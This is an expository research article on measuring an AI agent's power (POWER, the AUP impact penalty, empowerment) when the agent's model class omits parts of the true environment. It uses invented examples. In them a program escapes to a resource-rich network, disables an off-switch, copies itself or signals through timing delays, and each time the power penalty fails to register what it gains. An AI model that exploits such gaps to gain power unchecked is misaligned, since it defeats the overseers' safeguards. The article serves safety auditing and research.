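# Measuring an agent's power when its model class cannot contain the true environment

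## Power measures, model classes and a worked example

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent's power is its ability to bring about a range of outcomes, whether or not it ever uses that ability. Money, working machinery and freedom of movement all add to it. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure power, partly to understand when agents seek it and partly to discourage them from seeking it. A designer can use such a measure to subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever an action changes the agent's power.

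What an agent can achieve depends on what its actions do, so every measure of power needs a description of the environment. An agent lacks the true description and calculates its power in models that its designers wrote or that it learned from data. If no model matches the true environment, the calculation may omit some of the ways the agent can influence the world. *Estimated power* is the value of a power measure in the agent's model, and *actual power* is its value in the true environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) drew this distinction in *Empowerment* for the measure they study. They noted that a poor world model can skew the value an agent computes, while the actual value depends on the agent's body and the world around it.

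### Attainable utility

Most of the work describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

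A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When reward depends only on the state, $Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest $Q^*_R(s,a)$ over the actions available in $s$. These optimal values are also called *attainable utility*. They measure what the agent could get if it pursued $R$, even if it is pursuing something else.

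### POWER, the AUP penalty and empowerment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view that some philosophers hold, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Attainable utility measures the ability to achieve one goal. They therefore average it over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions with bounded values, make two corrections, and call the result POWER:

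$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a kind of average per step; without it, the quantity would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, where no action leads to another state, the agent gets that state's reward, and its POWER is 1/2. In a state where it can either stay for good or move for good to a neighbouring state, it gets the higher of two rewards, and having this choice raises its POWER by 1/6, to 2/3.

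POWER also has a ceiling. It cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward found anywhere in the environment, and it reaches that ceiling when the agent can get to every state in one sure step and remain there. The choice of distribution matters a good deal: a distribution that rewards only being switched off gives the switched-off state the greatest POWER of all. (The paper's main theorems concern how often optimal policies seek POWER when the environment has certain symmetries.)

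The definition assumes that the agent will find the best policy, so it can overstate the agent's power. Any given person could follow a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person has the power to win. The same paper therefore offers a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In its example, a left room has two lasting outcomes, both easy to reach, and a right room has three, two of which each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ at its limit of 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right (the arithmetic is added here as an illustration). An agent that has not found the two rare actions knows only one outcome on the right, so the variant gives 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, reversing the ranking. Those actions are hard to find only because they are rare, so with enough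 trials the agent would find them and its known power would rise to its actual power.

The second measure belongs to actions rather than states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, with no claim that any of them is the right goal, and assumes that the agent has a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing. The AUP penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

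$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\text{no-op})\big|.$$

The agent then divides the penalty by a scale, such as the sum of the no-op values, and maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the scaled penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. In practice the agent learns the $Q$ values as it acts, and the paper proves that they converge. The auxiliary rewards can be random. The experiments in small gridworlds used thirty random rewards by default, and five were enough to prevent the side effects tested.

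The AUP penalty uses the absolute value of changes in ability, so it penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that foresees being switched off can raise all its attainable utilities by avoiding shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The absolute value therefore lets the penalty limit power, though how strongly it does so is a separate question. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and disclaims having a reliable way to keep agents from seeking power.

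Empowerment dispenses with rewards. In the formulation that Salge and colleagues review, it is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_{n+1} \mid s).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an observer's uncertainty about the later reading $S_{n+1}$ shrinks when the observer learns which $n$ actions the agent took. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. In the usual version, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not react to what happens along the way. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. In the maze that introduced the idea, the agent can step in four directions or stay put, and the reachable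 states are the squares it could occupy after $n$ steps. If there are eight such squares, its empowerment is 3 bits.

The definition is still in use. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses the same $n$-step quantity, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds an explicit sensor, a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. In all versions, influence that the sensor does not register contributes nothing to empowerment, and the matrix makes this explicit.

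The measures can disagree. The POWER paper by Turner and colleagues objects that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon $n$, and gives a small environment in which the value keeps changing depending on whether $n$ is odd or even. It also gives a pair of environments with equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent has more control over its path in one of them. *Conservative Agency* argues that empowerment depends too much on how one encodes the actions. But all three measures are functions of the transition probabilities, so an agent with the wrong probabilities will compute the wrong power by any of them.

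### Model classes and the grain of truth

How an agent comes to have wrong transition probabilities, and whether it can correct them, depends on the set of models it started with. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) sets out the standard Bayesian account. Its agent is a practical approximation of AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable environment. The paper uses the same kind of mathematical object, a probability distribution over observations and rewards given the agent's actions, to describe both the true environment and the agent's subjective model of it.

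The *model class* $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments to which the agent can assign probability. Each environment $\rho$ in the class gets a prior weight $w_\rho > 0$, and the weights sum to 1. The agent predicts with the weighted average of all the models, the mixture. After it has taken actions $a$ and seen observations $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new weight

$$w'_\rho = \frac{w_\rho\,\rho(x\mid a)}{\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(x\mid a)}.$$

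For a learner without an explicit prior, such as a neural network, the model class is the set of environments that some setting of its parameters can represent.

The prior has a *grain of truth* if the true environment is in the class and has positive weight. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this condition *realizability*. A class that does not contain the true environment is *misspecified*. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why misspecification should be normal for an agent that is part of its environment. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, so it would not fit inside the agent.

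"Grain of truth" comes from game theory, where it is a condition on what players believe about each other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, recall Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 result: if each player in an infinitely repeated game gives positive prior probability to the others' actual policies, and each plays optimally given its beliefs, play converges to an approximate equilibrium. Enlarging the class of policies that players consider can break the condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other defects, then defect for ever". A player who responds optimally to any prior over these policies follows one of them, so each player's true policy is in the other's class. If the class also includes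 tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the optimal response to the larger class lies outside it and the condition fails.

Enlarging a model class therefore does not always make it contain the true environment. This is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this condition technically demanding in games, whereas in ordinary statistics it is mostly a convenient assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem that, when the condition holds, the mixture's predictions converge to the true distribution over what the agent will observe.

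### The worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A program is either in state H, its home machine, or in state N, a network with more resources. It has two actions, "send" and the no-op. The discount factor is 0.9. The single auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step in H and 10 for each step in N. In the true environment, "send" moves the program from H to N, where it stays forever, whatever it does next, but in the agent's model "send" does nothing.

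Inside the model both actions leave the program in H, which pays 1 a step:

$$V^*(H) = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10.$$

With only one reward function there is nothing to average over, and

$$\text{POWER}(H) = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,(10 - 1) = 1.$$

Both actions have the same value, $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the AUP penalty for "send" is $10 - 10 = 0$.

In the true environment the calculation starts from N, which pays 10 a step for ever and so has $V^*(N) = 10/(1-0.9) = 100$. Sending collects the 1 that H pays now and reaches N a step later:

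$$Q^*(H,\text{send}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 91.$$

Staying in H for ever would bring only 10, so the best policy is to send at once and $V^*(H) = 91$. Hence

$$\text{POWER}(H) = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,(91 - 1) = 10.$$

The no-op delays matters by a step, after which the program can still send:

$$Q^*(H,\text{no-op}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 91 = 82.9.$$

The true penalty for "send" is therefore $91 - 82.9 = 8.1$. As a check, sending now instead of one step later gains 9 extra units of reward once, at the next step, and discounting gives $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

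| Quantity, in state H | In the agent's model | In the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility $V^*(H)$ | 10 | 91 |
| POWER | 1 | 10 |
| AUP penalty for "send" | 0 | 8.1 |
| Empowerment, if the sensors tell H from N | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row comes from counting reachable states. The program can reach one state in the model and two in the true environment, and $\log_2 2 = 1$. The measures differ again once the program has sent. In N its POWER is still 10, but its empowerment has dropped to 0 bits because its actions there have no effect.

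Nothing in the left-hand column looks suspicious. If the model has no state N, the highest reward in it is 1. The agent's POWER is also 1, so the agent calculates that it has as much power as anyone could have in its position.

Even the true penalty of 8.1 understates what sending gains, which is $91 - 10 = 81$ compared with never sending. *Conservative Agency* discusses this weakness of comparing an action with a single no-op. In its example, an agent can disable its off-switch at either of two steps. Disabling it at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the paper's default discount factor of 0.996. The paper proposes using a model to look further ahead, past a run of no-ops, by which time an agent that had not disabled its off-switch would have been shut down. Looking further ahead would hardly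 change the present example, because the chance to send never expires. After any number of no-ops, the two optimal values are still 100 and 91, which differ by 9. The remedy also needs a model, and the model here contains no route to N.

### A small probability and a probability of zero

An agent that thinks "send" almost certainly does nothing differs greatly from one that cannot represent any other possibility. Suppose the agent has two models. In the first, with prior weight 0.999, "send" does nothing. In the second, with prior weight 0.001, it leads to N. Veness and colleagues show that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so the agent can compute attainable utility in the mixture as it would in a single model. If $p$ is the current weight on the second model, the attainable utility of H is $10 + 81p$, POWER is $1 + 9p$, and the penalty for "send" is $8.1p$.

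At $p = 0.001$ the penalty is only 0.0081, but evidence can increase it. Suppose the agent sees reports of other programs that tried sending, and each report is ten times as likely under the second model as under the first. The odds of the second model start at 1 to 999. Three reports bring them to about even, and the penalty to about 4.05. Three more bring $p$ to 0.999 and the penalty to 8.09. If the agent stays in H and observes only its own inaction, both models predict the same observations, so $p$ does not change.

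Even if the agent is initially sceptical of the true environment, its total prediction error stays surprisingly small. Veness and colleagues prove that if the true environment has prior weight $w$, the agent's expected squared prediction errors, summed over its whole existence, are at most $-\ln w$. This bound is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001 and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million.

If the second model is removed from the class, its weight is zero. Bayes' rule computes each later weight by multiplying the earlier one by a likelihood, so the weight stays zero however many reports the agent receives, and the bound $-\ln w$ is infinite. If the remaining model allows for false reports, the agent attributes them all to error. If that model gives the reports zero probability, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the updated weights are undefined. The power estimate doesn't change in either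 case. The path from H to N is an *unrepresentable route*, a real way of influencing the world that appears in no model in the class. It differs from the rare actions in the right-hand room, which the agent had merely failed to find.

### Why the estimate matters

A power penalty is meant to make the agent forgo actions that bring it a lot of power for little task reward. Suppose the program's task gives a reward of 0.05 for sending from H and zero for anything else. Take $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in *Conservative Agency*, and divide the penalty by the no-op value, as that paper does. With the true figures, the penalty for sending is $0.67 \times 8.1/82.9$, or about 0.065. This exceeds the reward of 0.05, so the agent stays in H. With the model's figures, the penalty is $0.67 \times 0/10 = 0$, so the agent sends. Its attainable utility is then 91, against 82.9 for the no-op, which is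 the gain the penalty was meant to discourage.

Turner and colleagues' published gridworld tests of AUP included planning agents with perfect models of their gridworlds. The auxiliary values came from thousands of practice episodes in those same worlds, so the tests did not pose this problem. The good results, including an agent that left its off-switch alone, show what the penalty does when the model contains the relevant routes.

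A designer who doubts the agent's model might raise $\lambda$, which can deter the agent from routes it thinks unlikely. With a weight of 0.001 on the second model, a $\lambda$ above about 62 would have kept the program in H. But in the gridworlds, any $\lambda$ above 1 already stopped the agent from ever reaching its goal. If a route is in none of the models, the penalty for it is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$.

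## Finding which routes to influence the model class leaves out

No penalty weight can account for a route that is missing from every model, so anyone relying on a power estimate has to look for such routes separately. The agent cannot do this alone, because it would search with the same models. A designer or auditor can compare the model class with an independent description of the real system, including its hardware, its permissions and the people who deal with it.

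A route is a sequence of states and actions, and a model contains the route if it gives the whole sequence positive probability. A single impossible step excludes the route, so the auditor can check it one step at a time. For each step, the auditor checks whether the model has the action, whether it distinguishes the state before the step from the state after it, and whether any model in the class allows the action to cause the change. Steps that depend on how another learning agent responds, or that alter the machinery computing the agent's own actions, need separate treatment.

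Because the auditor's description will also have gaps, the comparison can reveal a missing route but cannot show that the class is complete. Examples below without a cited source are invented. Those about the program in states H and N use the same rewards and discount factor as before.

### Actions, states and mechanisms

An action is missing when the system has an output that its model does not list. Suppose a program can print any of four messages, and its model has one action for each. The time it takes to print also varies, and another process on the same machine can measure the delay. If the delay has two distinguishable lengths, the program has eight outputs and can convey 3 bits per message, but its model includes only four outputs, or 2 bits. Attainable utility and empowerment are both maxima over what the agent can do, and here the model computes them without the extra outputs. The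 AUP penalty does not distinguish slow printing from ordinary printing. The program will not plan to use the delay, but a training process that rewards results could favour computations that run slowly at useful moments.

A model can leave out a state entirely, as a model that covers only the home machine leaves out N, or it can merge states that differ in what the agent can do next. Suppose "send" works only if the program holds a password, and a third action, "fetch", obtains it. With the password, attainable utility is 91, as before. Without it, the best policy is to fetch first, which is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 91 = 82.9$. A no-op delays this by one step and is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 82.9 = 75.61$, so the true penalty for fetching is $82.9 - 75.61 = 7.29$.

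Now suppose the model has a single state H, whether or not the program holds the password. In this model "fetch" and the no-op both lead from H back to H, so fetching the password, the step that gains the access, has no penalty. Suppose also that the program held the password half the times it tried to send, so the model gives "send" a success probability of one half. The attainable utility of H is then about 83.6 and the penalty for "send" about 7.4. The program incurs this penalty even when it has no password and sending does nothing. An auditor who looked only at the penalty for "send" would think the model included the route.

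A mechanism is missing when the models in the class include the right actions and states, but none of them lets the action affect the state. This is the fault in the original example, where "send" does nothing in the model. A model with this fault can still predict well. Suppose a program transmits at random half the time, and traffic on a shared line is heavy exactly when the program transmitted a step earlier. Every model in the program's class gives heavy traffic a fixed probability, whatever the program does. The model with probability 1/2 matches the observed frequency, yet the program's empowerment over the traffic is 0 bits in that model and 1 bit in reality. Since accuracy on past data doesn't rule out this fault, the auditor can check, for each variable that matters, whether any setting of the model's parameters makes that variable's distribution depend on the agent's actions.

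### Other agents that respond

An agent's power over others depends on how they respond to it. One example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the no-op and a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every round in which the opponent cooperates. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat and has been cooperating, the agent loses one round of cooperation a step after it defects, and the AUP penalty for defecting is 0.9. If the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then never again, the agent loses cooperation in every later round, and the penalty is $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. In a model where the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability, the penalty is 0.

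A model class made up of fixed probabilities of cooperation omits all of the agent's influence over the opponent, even if it predicts the rate of cooperation well. To include that influence, the class must contain opponents that respond to the agent, including opponents that learn about the agent while it learns about them. A learning opponent acts on its own beliefs about the agent, so the class must contain whatever strategy those beliefs produce.

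Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the convergence result described earlier, which applies to players who know their own payoffs. If the players' beliefs about each other have a grain of truth, they learn to predict each other's play and therefore converge. Players can have such beliefs if they choose from a set of strategies that includes their own best replies to what they believe about that set. Finding a set like this that isn't too narrow is the *grain-of-truth problem*.

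Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed why this is hard. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs meet a diversity condition called neutrality, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain it would not play. An earlier version under the same title, Nachbar (1996), explains the reasoning. Start with a set of "conventional" strategies, for example all those that a program of limited complexity can carry out. One would like the set to have two properties:

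- **Prediction:** each player can learn to predict any opponent who plays a conventional strategy.
- **Optimisation:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs.

Neutrality requires the set to treat the players and their actions alike, whatever the payoffs. If a strategy is in the set, so are its trivial variants, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped. For every randomising strategy, the set must also contain a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising strategy might have taken.

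The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and the first player wins if the coins match. Suppose a deterministic strategy $s$ is the first player's best response to its beliefs. If the second player uses a strategy $s'$ that always shows the opposite of what $s$ shows, the first player loses every round. $s'$ is hardly more complicated than $s$, and by neutrality the second player's set contains a strategy of this kind. If the first player could learn to predict $s'$, it would foresee the losses and abandon $s$. So if $s$ is its best response, its beliefs must prevent it from learning to predict $s'$, and prediction fails. Randomising does not remove the conflict, because whenever a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might end up playing.

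Nachbar's theorem covers players with any degree of patience in matching pennies and several other games, and sufficiently impatient players in games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better). In these games, if a designer gives an agent every opponent up to some level of complexity, the best responses to that class exceed the limit, and a higher limit leaves out the best responses to the larger class. No other method of prediction could cover every opponent either. Nachbar points out that for any rule that forecasts a two-action opponent, there is an opponent that always takes the action the rule gives the lower probability, so the forecast probability is off by at least 1/2 every time.

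Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a larger class of games and a more general diversity condition. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that the first of the two requirements is stronger than necessary for convergence. Players only have to learn to predict optimal play, which is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Norman's result is less helpful for estimating power, because attainable utility also depends on how others would react to moves the agent would not make in optimal play.

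### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class that does contain its own best responses. They had to avoid an infinite regress, in which two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs and neither program finishes. They replaced the simulation with queries to a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that any program in the class can consult.

A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. The oracle returns 1 if $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if that probability is less than $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may return either value, and may choose at random.

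Letting the oracle randomise prevents a contradiction. $T$ can query the oracle about itself, so $T$ could be a program that queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be false. If the oracle returns 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to randomise.

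With the oracle in place, the construction goes as follows.

1. Take every randomised program that can consult the oracle, and treat each one as an environment. Some of these programs never finish, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. The oracle's answers assign the remainder, so every program defines a complete environment. These environments form the model class.

2. Form the Bayesian mixture of all of them. A program with the oracle can compute this mixture, so the mixture belongs to the class.

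3. Find the best policy for an environment in the class. Suppose there are two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\big(V^*(\alpha) - V^*(\beta) + 1\big)$, and query whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the oracle returns 1, and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle picks the action. (Calculating the values to more and more decimal places would never establish that they were equal, so the agent needs the oracle to break the tie.)

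4. Apply step 3 to the mixture from step 2. The result is a Bayes-optimal agent for the whole class, and it is itself a program with the oracle. An environment that contains such agents is therefore in the class.

This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain that the class violates the neutrality condition on randomising strategies, because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the class. Leike and colleagues had earlier claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem followed immediately for known repeated games, but they had not built the required class of strategies or proved the claim. Wyeth and colleagues do both, and find that the players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian.

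In an unknown game, the players must learn the rules as well as each other's behaviour. A grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives the true environment positive probability, is then no longer enough to ensure that they learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies where both players' priors have a grain of truth. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the second always shows heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Each could do better, but believes that any departure from its habit will very probably bring zero reward for ever, so neither experiments and discovers its mistake.

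The example shows that an agent can underestimate its power even when its model class is complete. The second player learns to predict the results of its own habit correctly and believes that no other policy is better, so it estimates its attainable reward at about 1/3 per round. Against an opponent that kept playing heads, heads, tails, it could win every round.

Thompson sampling makes the players explore. A player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues showed that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing nearly the best response to the others tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues also proved that the Thompson-sampling players are themselves in the class, provided that a program can calculate their prior weights to any desired precision and the weights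 sum to 1. A player in this setting need not know whether there are other players, or how many, because it considers each environment as a whole, and some environments contain other players. The lack of a component labelled "other agent" is therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that a class omits other agents.

Even this result covers less than a power penalty requires. Leike and colleagues observe that the players generally do not learn to predict what would happen in situations they never enter. The AUP penalty depends on many such situations, because the agent may never pursue the auxiliary rewards. Even if the true environment is in the class, the agent may never collect the evidence it needs to learn the right value.

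### Do the players share an oracle?

These theorems assume that every player consults the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ at exact ties and in the probability they assign to programs that never finish, because the definition leaves both open.

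If the two players use different oracles, the first may again face an opponent it cannot represent. Each oracle gives a class of only countably many strategies, while the set of all strategies is uncountable, so every class omits some. According to Wyeth and colleagues, any probability distribution is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. So whichever oracle the first player uses, the second could use another to follow a strategy outside the first player's class.

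The assumption matters less when the other agents are ordinary software. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains every computable environment, whichever oracle the player uses. The true environment is therefore in the class if the other agents are programs that consult no oracle and the rest of the environment is computable. But an agent with this guarantee must itself have an oracle, and no physical computer has one. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. Nothing in the program's output shows how close it has come, so an agent stopped at any given time cannot tell which opponents its approximation still gets wrong.

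The solution also relies on exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a 2001 result in which Foster and Young add a small random real number to each player's payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if its two actions have exactly equal value, which has probability zero after the perturbation. Both players then act predictably, so either they fail to predict each other or they pass up an easy win. Reflective oracles avoid this partly because the class is countable, which rules out payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs until the values are equal. The forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests avoiding the grain-of-truth requirement through infra-Bayesianism instead, which allows agents to have models that describe only part of the environment.

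The simplest approach for an auditor is to record which kinds of response the agent's model class can represent. Estimates of the agent's power over the same person will differ depending on whether the agent models that person as choosing moves at fixed frequencies, remembering the last three rounds, or updating beliefs about the agent.

### The agent as a physical system

An *embedded agent* is part of the environment it acts on. It runs on hardware that its own actions and other parts of the environment can damage or improve. AIXI, the idealised learner introduced earlier, does not represent any of this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after the view that mind and body are separate. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose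 that the game is running the player.

AIXI's model class is enormous, but it contains no environment that runs AIXI. For each environment in the class, some program can approximate the probabilities from below, with a series of estimates that only increase. AIXI chooses an action by maximising expected reward over a mixture of all these environments, which is harder to compute than any environment in the class. A world containing AIXI's hardware would have to generate AIXI's choices, so it too would be harder to compute than anything in the class. Practical approximations to AIXI are ordinary programs, so this argument does not apply to them, but MIRI's point that an exact self-model would not fit inside the agent still applies.

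The standard illustration is the anvil argument. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that could drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. Each of AIXI's hypotheses predicts percepts from actions and assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the actions. Some of them predict zero reward once the anvil falls. But AIXI cannot reach that prediction by reasoning that the computer produces its choices and that the anvil would crush the computer, so it might drop the anvil to see what happens.

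A smaller model class may leave out the loss entirely. Suppose the program in H has an action "wipe" that erases its own code, after which it collects no reward. The true value of wiping is 1, the reward for the current step. The no-op has a value of 82.9, so the AUP penalty for wiping should be 81.9. If the program keeps running in every model whatever it does, "wipe" leaves it in H and the penalty is 0. The power calculation then includes no change in the agent's ability to choose. It would also leave out the effect of copying the program to a second machine, since no state in the model records how many copies are running.

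### Putting the agent's actions into the model

The most direct fix is to have the model predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called *joint AIXI*, which uses a universal mixture to predict the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on about the simplest environment there is, in which every action is 0 or 1 and the next percept copies it. An agent there has complete control over its next percept, or 1 bit of empowerment at each step. They show that for some sequence of actions joint AIXI does not learn this. However long the sequence runs, the probability it assigns to the copied percept keeps falling short of 1 by some fixed margin, and its probability for the entire run of correct percepts tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI does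 learn it, because its mixture contains the copying environment, so the mixture's probability for the entire run can never fall below that environment's prior weight.

The proof that learning can fail uses an adversarially chosen action sequence that no program could compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because AIXI's actions come from a process outside the model class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. In use, joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce a sequence that makes its learning fail. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a deployed agent would misjudge its control over such a simple world.

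The failure also depends on the fact that the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, because some of the processes in it stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 at each step, the agent's predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

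Even if joint AIXI learns to predict well, its predictions are a doubtful basis for measuring power. It treats its own action as evidence about which process is generating the history. Wyeth and Hutter link this to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. Suppose the program has two equally likely hypotheses: either a network is open and the program sends with probability 0.9, or the network is closed and the program sends with probability 0.1. Sending has no effect on the network. Under joint reasoning, the probability that the network is open is 0.9 if the program sends and 0.1 if it does not. With a reward of 1 for an open network, the program would seem to gain 0.8 by sending. A model that takes the action as given without treating it as evidence gives 0.5 in both cases. If a model includes the agent, an auditor should also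 check that it still separates the effects of an action from its correlates.

Other proposals change more of the framework. *Reflective AIXI* uses the oracles described above to put the agent at the same level of computability as its environments, so that the class can include a world containing the agent. Self-AIXI adds uncertainty about the agent's own policy. In Orseau and Ring's *space-time embedded intelligence*, the most extreme version of the agent is just a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this last approach captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. They favour reflective AIXI, but have a serious reservation about its unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

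### Is an approximate self-model enough?

People avoid falling anvils without an exact model of their own brains, and AIXI's defenders argue that an agent could do the same. Suppose engineers interfere with the agent's hardware in small, harmless ways, so that its body sometimes does something the agent didn't choose. The agent can work out what it would have chosen, given its percepts, and compare this with what it saw its body do. Over time it learns which physical events make the two differ.

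None of this requires a hypothesis that contains the agent, because AIXI's class already includes environments that sometimes replace the chosen action with another according to a computable rule. If minor tampering with the computer garbles a few actions, the simplest extrapolation is that crushing it would garble all of them for good. The agent would then expect little reward after dropping the anvil and would leave it alone. This argument is informal and depends on the agent having safely experienced some interference before it handles anything dangerous. But it makes a good case that avoiding damage takes only a rough model of how physical events affect the agent's actions.

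An agent can predict the effects of damage to its computer more easily than the effects of an upgrade. A rough model is enough to predict that it will choose badly if the computer breaks. To predict how much more it could achieve with a much better computer, the agent would have to anticipate plans that it can't yet find.

Attainable utility hides this problem because it assumes the best possible policy. In the earlier right-hand room, an upgrade that let the agent find the two rare actions would leave POWER unchanged and raise only the variant based on known policies, from 1/2 to 3/4. To calculate that rise before taking the upgrade, the agent would need a model of what its improved self would discover. So an auditor listing the routes that run through the agent's own hardware should list damage and upgrades separately, because a model that passes the test on damage may still contain nothing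 about upgrades.

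## Predicting what the agent will learn when no hypothesis is true

An agent whose model class omits a route still divides all its probability among the models it has. Under Bayes' rule, evidence against some of these models raises the probability of others, even if all of them are false. An auditor who knows both the model class and the real system can often predict which model will gain the most probability, and therefore what power the agent will think it has.

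### The closest hypothesis

The prediction depends on how far each hypothesis is from the truth, and the relevant distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If an observation $x$ has true probability $p(x)$, and a hypothesis gives it probability $q(x)$, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero only if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen.

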